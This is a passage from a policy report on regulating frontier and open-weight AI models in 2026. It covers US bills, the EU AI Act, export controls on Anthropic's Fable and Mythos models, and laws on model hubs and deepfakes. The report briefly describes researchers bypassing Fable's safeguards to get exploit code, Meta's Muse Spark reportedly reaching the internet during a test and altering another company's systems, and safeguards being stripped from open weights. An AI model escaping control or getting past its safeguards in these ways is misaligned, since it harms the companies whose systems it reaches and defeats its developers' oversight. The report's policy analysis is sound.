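| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | An evaluation, but no safety standard | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

Uncertainty about a model tends to keep it off the market under the MONITOR Act, because the developer needs approval, but tends to result in its release under Anthropic's draft, because the government needs a court order to intervene. The other two proposals fall between these. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already let the Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that it left the decision to release a dangerous model with the developer. Both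 accounts can be true, because the Secretary could have the power to suspend a model without being required to approve it before release.

Several of these texts use the same figures to define a catastrophe. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Trahan's office published it in July, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The June draft did not require a single incident. Under the Act, developers must look for these risks and reduce them. Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers, which mirror California's laws, but allows a model to be blocked only if the risk is also imminent and comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

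The single-incident requirement excludes a lot of ordinary crime. If a model helps criminals carry out 2,000 ransomware attacks that each cost the victim $500,000, the total damage is $1 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. These losses could justify other measures, such as cutting off abusive accounts, but they would not count as a catastrophe under these definitions.

California's SB 53 also uses a limited version of marginal risk. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. A regulator would therefore compare a new model with a library or a search engine, but not with last year's open models. This avoids the problem of small increases in risk adding up, because developers can't use earlier releases to justify the next one. However, a model could count as dangerous under the law even when an equally capable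 one is already free to download.

Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than Calvin fears, because a court that had just found an imminent risk of mass casualties would presumably consider that harm anyway. The requirement that the risk be imminent matters more, because someone might spend months modifying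 a model before using it in an attack, and a government could hardly prove on release day that the attack was imminent.

A serious argument for involving a court is that an official who can stop any product can also punish a company for its politics or favour its rivals. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft after becoming a target of "a capricious executive branch". The senators' plan in September would have used the opposite order, letting the government block a model and the company then challenge the decision in federal court.

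The order matters most for open weights. If a court takes three weeks to rule on a hosted model, the provider can still switch it off at the end. If the developer publishes the weights during those three weeks, the government has lost whatever the judge decides. A law could let an agency impose a short hold on publication and require it to justify anything longer in court. This would protect developers from indefinite delays without letting them settle the case by uploading a file. (Some lawyers would object that even a short hold is an unconstitutional restraint on speech.)

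### Whether the bills would end open releases

Hashim and colleagues describe no separate rule for open weights in any of the three bills, so the treatment of open releases depends largely on what counts as deploying a model. California's SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which plainly covers publishing weights. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". If Congress gives deployment the same meaning as California does, an open release will face the same evaluation as a hosted one.

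The main provisions of the SAFE draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, require frontier models to meet the government's safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. They don't ban publishing weights, though critics claim that the draft would end open releases altogether. An open model could pass if tests showed that it was not very dangerous even without its safeguards. By OpenAI's measurements, gpt-oss might well have passed in 2025. Many smaller open models would probably not count as frontier models.

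The claim is more plausible for the most capable open models. A standard could require that safeguards keep working after release, and no developer can promise this about weights that anyone can retrain. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, which might deter publication even without a ban. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office, describes a "targeted" emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. If developers had to guarantee that they could carry out such an order, they could not publish weights.

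SB 1047 ran into the same difficulty. Its early versions required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and open-source developers complained that they could not do this for other people's copies. Legislators then limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. The same limit in the SAFE Act would answer this part of the criticism. As drafted, the Act would let the government stop open releases of frontier models, but whether it did so would depend on standards that nobody has written yet.

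Those standards would also come late. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, they would by then match closed models released about a year after the law passed.

The MONITOR Act could be stricter, because the government would only have to refuse approval. It could also be more flexible if the regulator could approve a model for hosted access but not for download. Anthropic's draft would restrict open releases the least, because the government would have to prove in court, before the upload, that a catastrophe was imminent. A later order would achieve much less.

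### The voluntary federal review

The US government already reviews some frontier models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the programme secretive and "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or another intervention. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A White House group called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

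Open-weight models are apparently exempt. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, traces this partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were mainly fighting suggestions that the administration would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for the copying of American models' abilities. MacCarthy agrees with them that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't think this justifies exempting them from safety reviews.

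One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, so that version could escape review under the exemption. This is a strong argument against the exemption because publishing weights is irreversible and, if anything, needs an earlier check than a closed release does.

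Defenders of the exemption reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless, since users can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs, although the provider of a closed model has a chance to step in. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. This kind of review is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because attackers will actually have the stripped version.

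MacCarthy accepts that a review has force only if it is backed by a ban. The technology reporter Tony Peng argues that such a ban would fail, because published weights spread around the world in minutes and only law-abiding Americans would lose access. MacCarthy compares this with the claim that gun laws disarm only honest people, and argues that anyone who wants the weights must go through a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company, which are subject to US law. That overstates the government's control, since people can also share weights through BitTorrent and run them on their own machines. MacCarthy argues more convincingly that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies, though it would do less to stop the few people planning an attack.

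Many of the strongest open models come from China, where an American approval rule would not apply. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States, open or closed, and using access to that market as leverage in talks with China. A Chinese developer that earns money from American customers would then have a reason to submit its models, but one that doesn't could ignore the rule and keep publishing.

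### The EU's exemption and its power to recall

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not require a provider of a general-purpose model to get permission before releasing it, but the provider has to meet certain duties and can face penalties afterwards. A provider that qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or supply information to the companies that build on the model. It still has to have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

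To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. Some open-weight models are therefore not exempt. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and under the Commission's guidelines, restrictions of this kind disqualify a licence.

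The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. Its provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model that crosses the 10²⁵ compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its abilities, its number of users and other criteria. This power matters for efficient models like DeepSeek's V3, which fall below the threshold.

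Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-weight models are easier to evaluate because the Commission can download them.

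A recall is much harder. The Act defines recalling an AI system, meaning a finished product, as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, but gives no separate definition for models. A car maker can write to registered owners, but a developer has no such list of the people who hold its weights. In some cases the developer can't withdraw permission to use them either. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms.

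In a recall, the Commission could probably require a provider to delete its own copies, ask model hubs to do the same, warn known business customers and stop supporting the model. European companies that use the model in their products might have to replace it, and many would do so to avoid legal trouble. But a hospital that runs the model offline might never hear about the recall, and criminals would ignore it. The Commission would do better to raise its concerns while the model is still only hosted, since the Act lets it open talks with a provider before ordering anything.

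## Using export controls on models

By December 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls to block two AI models, while Congress was still debating whether to create a power to block dangerous models. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules restricting the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders. These rules long predate chatbots, and they suit a model file that a company keeps secret better than a service anyone can use or a file anyone can download.

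### How an export control works

Most US controls on civilian products with military uses are in the Export Administration Regulations. A 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, gives the Commerce Department authority over these rules, and an agency within the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs the system. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, such as advanced chips, and gives each kind a classification number. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad checks whether the combination of classification number, destination, buyer and intended use requires a licence. If it does, the company has to apply to BIS and wait for an answer.

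The list also includes software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Technology doesn't have to leave the country to count as an export. If a chip company in California shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. Sharing the design with a US citizen or permanent resident doesn't count as an export.

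BIS can also act without changing the list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter that tells it a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letters take effect at once, which makes them useful in an emergency, but they are private, and nobody outside the government can check its reasons beforehand. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used the letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule.

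The regulations generally don't cover technology and software that someone has already published. One reason is practical, since requiring a licence for a textbook would achieve nothing if foreign readers could find it in a library. Another is constitutional. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of access to information, which was also at issue in the encryption cases of the 1990s. Weights that anyone can download fit the exclusion well, but it has exceptions. Since 2020, for example, BIS has kept control of some computer files for making guns even after someone posts them online. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for weights, but developers would almost certainly challenge it in court.

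### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration published the first US export control on model weights in January 2025, in its last week in office. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped how much computing power those in the middle tier could import. It also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A company needed a licence to copy such weights to most foreign countries. A companion provision extended the control to some models trained abroad with American technology.

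The category excluded all published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The second exclusion applied the idea of marginal risk, and it meant that the control would have relaxed automatically as open models improved. A series of open releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could therefore have freed increasingly capable closed models from control.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects to the first exclusion because it left most open-source AI outside the control. A developer might have needed a licence to place its weights in a single data centre in Brazil, but would not have needed one to post equally powerful weights for the whole world. This difference makes more sense if the aim was to prevent the theft or diversion of secret weights, but the rule could not stop a developer from giving its weights away.

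In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion over which parts were still in effect. BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 and, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), had never enforced it. The repeal removed category 4E091, the licence requirement for weights, the provision on foreign-trained models and the definition of "model weights", according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

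### The order against Mythos and Fable

By then the same administration had gone much further than the rule it was repealing. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

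At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The requirement covered transfers to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, and breaking it could bring criminal penalties.

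The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and checking their location would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* by the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), and it switched off both models for everyone.

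The shutdown affected some companies that might not have known they were using Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents that sent requests to Fable in the background. If access returned only for Americans, these customers would also have to work out which employees could use each tool.

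The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He also said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work.

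Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had seen only a narrow bypass that turned up minor, already known flaws. It later repeated the researchers' tests on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot.

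If these results are right, the reported bypass added almost no risk, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same thing with any of the other models. Fable may still have been unsafe, since a different bypass might have unlocked much more of the underlying model's ability, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. But every advanced hosted model carries that risk, so it can't explain an order against only one company.

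Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments (S&P Global (2026)). The public has not seen an evaluation that supports the order. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards, the case for an emergency shutdown looks rather weak.

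### The way back

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos without a licence to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again, but Fable remained unavailable.

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable. It went to a short list of known organizations, most of them working on defence, while Fable had gone to the general public. Who uses a model can matter more to an export regulator than what the model refuses to do.

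On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter says Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

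The lack of procedure worried members of both parties. On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu had sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public before treating the models as an emerging technology, as they understood the 2018 law to require. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and argued that "is informed" letters didn't need one.

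An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on one company. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part voluntarily. This threat helps make the federal review voluntary only in name. It also gives the government much of the power of an approval system without the published tests, deadlines and appeals that a statute could provide.

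### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order's legal basis depended on what Anthropic was considered to be exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the government controls | What counts as the export | Who needs a licence holder's permission | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Copying the file abroad, or letting a foreign employee work with it | Foreign staff and data centres | Good |
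| Dangerous answers | Giving a foreigner information needed to build or use a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for such information | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | Answering a foreigner's question, whatever it is about | Every foreign user | Weak |

Restricting exports of the weights would have been the most conventional choice, but Fable's weights never left Anthropic's control when customers used the model. Such a restriction would mainly have affected the company's foreign researchers, including some who might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick's letter instead covered any access to the models.

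Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. *Harvard Law Review* argues that an ordinary user receives neither. Someone who asks Fable to summarize a contract sees the summary but not the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release if the technology itself isn't revealed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that in three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

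The House seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government's best reply is that a competitor could use distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This could give the competitor part of the model's ability without the weights. If enough answers can transfer the technology, access to the model may amount to a release of that technology.

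*Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that people can barely read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't matter there, even though the work is laborious but possible, it is hard to see why it should matter for a model. The analogy isn't perfect, because sending object code abroad is still subject to export rules, and distillation may be easier than reverse engineering. Still, it suggests that a few questions from one user aren't enough to count as an export of the model. A control aimed at accounts that send millions of suspicious queries would address the concern much better than a ban on all foreigners.

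Rozenshtein's middle possibility avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. An answer that gave a foreigner working attack code might count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build or use.

The letter's geographical reach was also hard to justify. The letter relied partly on a rule against helping military intelligence services in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that those services might well want such a model, given its reported hacking ability. That is a reason to require a licence for supplying the model to China or Russia, but not for giving a paralegal in Canada access to it.

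Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web (2026)). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court decided whether hosted access is an export, and the episode set no legal precedent. The next company to receive such a letter would have strong arguments against it, but would probably follow Anthropic's example and comply first because of the criminal penalties.

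BIS had narrower options. Mayer Brown suggests that it could use its temporary category for items not yet on the control list, and publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Developers could then tell in advance whether the rule applied to them. They would still need a way to identify their users, which a provider with hundreds of millions of customers can't build in 90 minutes.

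### Which controls still work on open weights

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is just before the weights are published.

A licence requirement at that point would amount to a ban on publishing without permission. A developer can't upload a file for the whole American public and keep it from everyone else, since foreigners can use the same websites. The developer could check the identity of everyone who downloads the file, but Just Security points out that this would destroy the open access that makes such models useful. A licence requirement would also do little about misuse at home, because an American ransomware gang doesn't need an export licence to use a model against an American hospital. Export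 controls are therefore a poor substitute for an approval rule when the danger comes from criminals anywhere rather than from particular foreign governments.

Once a model's weights have been published, export controls on chips are more promising than controls on the weights. The rule that repealed 4E091 in November 2026 also restricted remote access to advanced chips. A company now needs a licence to export these chips if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This closes a gap that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in third countries. The requirement also has a stronger legal basis than the order against Anthropic, because it applies to the shipment of a physical product.

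Chip controls can delay future open models but can't do much about the use of existing ones. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. By the usual specifications, this is about 760 Nvidia H100s. A Chinese laboratory may need far more than that to train its next leading model, so the rule could slow it down. But a group that only wants to run a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about eight H100s.

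The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments. Data centres that already served Chinese firms above the threshold have until February 2027 to get a licence.

Strict controls also have commercial costs. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that they encourage buyers to switch to foreign alternatives, even inferior ones, and cut off revenue that American companies need to develop their next products. Switching is especially easy with open models. If American developers had to get a licence before publishing, a company in Jakarta or Berlin could immediately download a Chinese model instead.

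### Threats against Chinese developers

In July 2026 the Trump administration threatened to act against the Chinese developers themselves. Uren reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List were "on the table".

The Entity List names foreign organizations to which nobody may send American-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. Being listed can make it harder for a developer to obtain chips and tools, but it doesn't stop the developer from publishing a model or Americans from downloading it. The Commerce Department put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and the company still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

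Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a company at all. This would threaten Moonshot's income from American customers of its hosted service, and perhaps its ability to raise money. It is less clear that sanctions could stop someone from downloading free weights. The main US sanctions law doesn't allow the president to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion had already argued in its lawsuit that AI models fall into this category, but no court has settled that question either.

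Officials presented the threats as a response to copying. If distillation explains most of Moonshot's progress, cutting off its access to American models would slow the next Kimi. Uren is doubtful, and cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't think distillation could explain how well Kimi K3 performed, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects the technique to become less important as training methods change. Ball's view carries some weight because it goes against the interest of OpenAI, which would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese rivals.

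American companies that use or profit from open models objected. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. In September, Bessent's sanctions were still only under consideration.

When Kessler testified in July, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It had also written a rule extending the list to companies at least half owned by those on it, which would make it harder to evade a listing through a subsidiary. But it suspended the rule in November 2025, during a trade truce with China, and a year later prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). New listings of Chinese technology companies over AI had seemed certain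 to Uren in July, but as of early December BIS had apparently still not listed Moonshot.

### Controls from Beijing

China could restrict Chinese open models far more effectively than the United States could, because its government has authority over the developers before they publish. Washington can only make their business harder afterwards. China also has experience with controls on software. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

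In July 2026, Uren noted early reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. Until then, Beijing had good reasons to encourage open releases. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.AI, said in late 2025 that the company had to release its models openly to get people abroad to use them, and the government has promoted AI as a public good for humanity. But a model that can break into foreign companies can also break into Chinese ones, and Uren doubts the Chinese government will be comfortable with this for long.

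A Chinese licence requirement would also make American restrictions more effective. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, open models could fall further behind closed ones, and people who lost access to a restricted US model would have fewer substitutes. Defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack, would also lose access to those models, while Chinese agencies and favoured companies might keep it.

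No such plan has stopped a major release so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 after the reports appeared, and the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. At the start of December 2026, neither government was enforcing an export control that kept developers from publishing their models' weights.

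## Restricting the sites that host models and the organisations that use them

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can still regulate the hubs that host them and the organizations that run them. Lawmakers have gone furthest with sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of identifiable people) and AI-made images of child abuse. Some of these laws now apply to the models as well as the content, so they offer the best evidence of what rules on hubs can achieve.

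### What a hub can do, and what a law can require

When someone uploads a model, a hub can refuse it, label it, gate it or remove it later. Refusal is the most effective, since nobody can get a copy from that hub, but the hub has to judge a new file from little more than its name and description. A label helps honest users but doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model. A gate makes people log in, accept terms or wait for approval, so the hub at least has a record of who took a copy. Removal stops new downloads but doesn't affect copies people already have.

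The lightest legal duty is notice and removal, under which the hub must act once someone reports an illegal model. This suits a site like Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, because its staff don't have to inspect them all. But someone has to find the model before they can report it, and a woman is much more likely to come across a fake picture of herself, or hear about it from a friend, than to come across the model that produced it.

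A law can instead require a hub to look for forbidden models itself. The easiest check compares each upload with the digital fingerprints of files the hub has already removed, which catches exact copies. To find new models, staff have to check descriptions and sample images, or run the model and look at the results. Running a model to test whether it produces child-abuse images is legally risky, because making the images is a crime even for a tester. Britain's new law therefore lets a minister authorise organisations to possess such models for testing.

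A law can also make a hub identify the people who upload or download models. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, works through the hub's contract with uploaders. Its industry code, *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), treats a "model distribution platform" as a separate kind of service with its own duties. eSafety compares hubs to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers". After eSafety raised concerns about compliance, Hugging Face changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce the risk of their models producing child-abuse or pro-terror material. According to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*, the company must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Australia has no practical way to supervise thousands of foreign uploaders, but Hugging Face can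 close their accounts.

Such a law has to define what counts as a hub. In eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub argues that its limits on file size and bandwidth make it ill-suited to hosting models, although users can share a model's code there. This is a fair point about large weights, but many early deepfake tools were on GitHub, so a rule that covers only weights would miss part of the supply of such tools.

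### Counting deepfake models

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how many deepfake models people could download. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a hub for image models. An initial check showed that models with this tag were almost always made to imitate a real person. By the end of 2024, there were 34,439 models with the tag, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times. About 80 per cent were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that enable an existing image model to depict a new subject. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

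The researchers then took 15,349 variants of two families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded ones and labelled the rest by hand. About 2,080 were made to imitate real people, and 96 per cent of these targeted women. Only 197 were on Hugging Face. Some of the women were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

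Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) gives a similar total of 33,804 Civitai adapters that imitate identifiable people. The number of models is therefore fairly certain, but the number of sexual images they produced is not, because one download might lead to thousands of pictures or none. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but these tags don't help much, because Civitai banned explicit pictures of real people and uploaders therefore had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

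The study also suggests that the wording of a hub's rules matters. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child-abuse imagery. Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed to produce photorealistic minors, although someone sharing such a model would be unlikely to label it honestly. For adults, Civitai's rule restricted the sample images displayed rather than what the model could make, and tens of thousands of models stayed up.

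Identifying uploaders would have been much easier than identifying everyone who downloaded a model. All the celebrity models came from only 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, and about half the accounts uploaded just one. A hub could check the identity of a few thousand uploaders, or ask them to prove that the subject had consented, without demanding documents from the far larger number of people who download models for ordinary reasons.

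### Britain's offence for child-abuse image generators

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, including programs, files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but in late August the official text still marked this offence as "prospective", with no starting date. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain parts of the Act began on 29 June.

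The offence fills a gap in the law, because AI-made abuse images were already illegal in Britain but the models that offenders had tuned to produce them were not. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet cites an anonymous web page with links to models imitating 128 named victims of abuse. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material, identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet's percentage increase implies that the 2024 figure was 13.

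Because the offence covers possession, it applies to copies on private machines, which duties on hubs cannot cover. Police who find such a model on a seized computer would not also have to find the images. The offence gives people a reason not to keep the file, although it doesn't recover copies already distributed.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. The government says it will not criminalize AI developers, so a general image model stays legal even if offenders can easily adapt it. This puts little burden on legitimate developers, but it doesn't restrict the base models that offenders start from. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader law in Arkansas. Since April 2025, the state's attorney general has been able to sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards".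 An open-weight developer can't meet that standard with a filter that users can switch off, so it would probably have to remove sexual images from the training data, which makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

Under the British law, a hub that did not know what a user had uploaded is not guilty if it removed the model promptly after finding out. This is a notice-and-removal rule backed by the threat of prison, since directors who consent to an offence are also liable. But a hub that never checks uploads may never find out what they contain, so the rule gives hubs an incentive not to check. A separate duty to check uploads would remove that incentive.

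British law also covers adult victims. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought the offences of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult into force on 6 February 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the 2026 Act's offence for tools that generate intimate images applies to both individuals and companies.

### Payment firms and the Civitai models

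In the United States, payment companies forced a bigger change than any law on model-hosting sites had. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025. From 23 May, users could no longer start new memberships or buy the site currency they spent on generating images. The same month, Civitai banned AI models made to depict real people, citing new laws in the United States and Europe as well as pressure over payments, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another hosting site, Tensor.Art, then temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of the same payment pressure.

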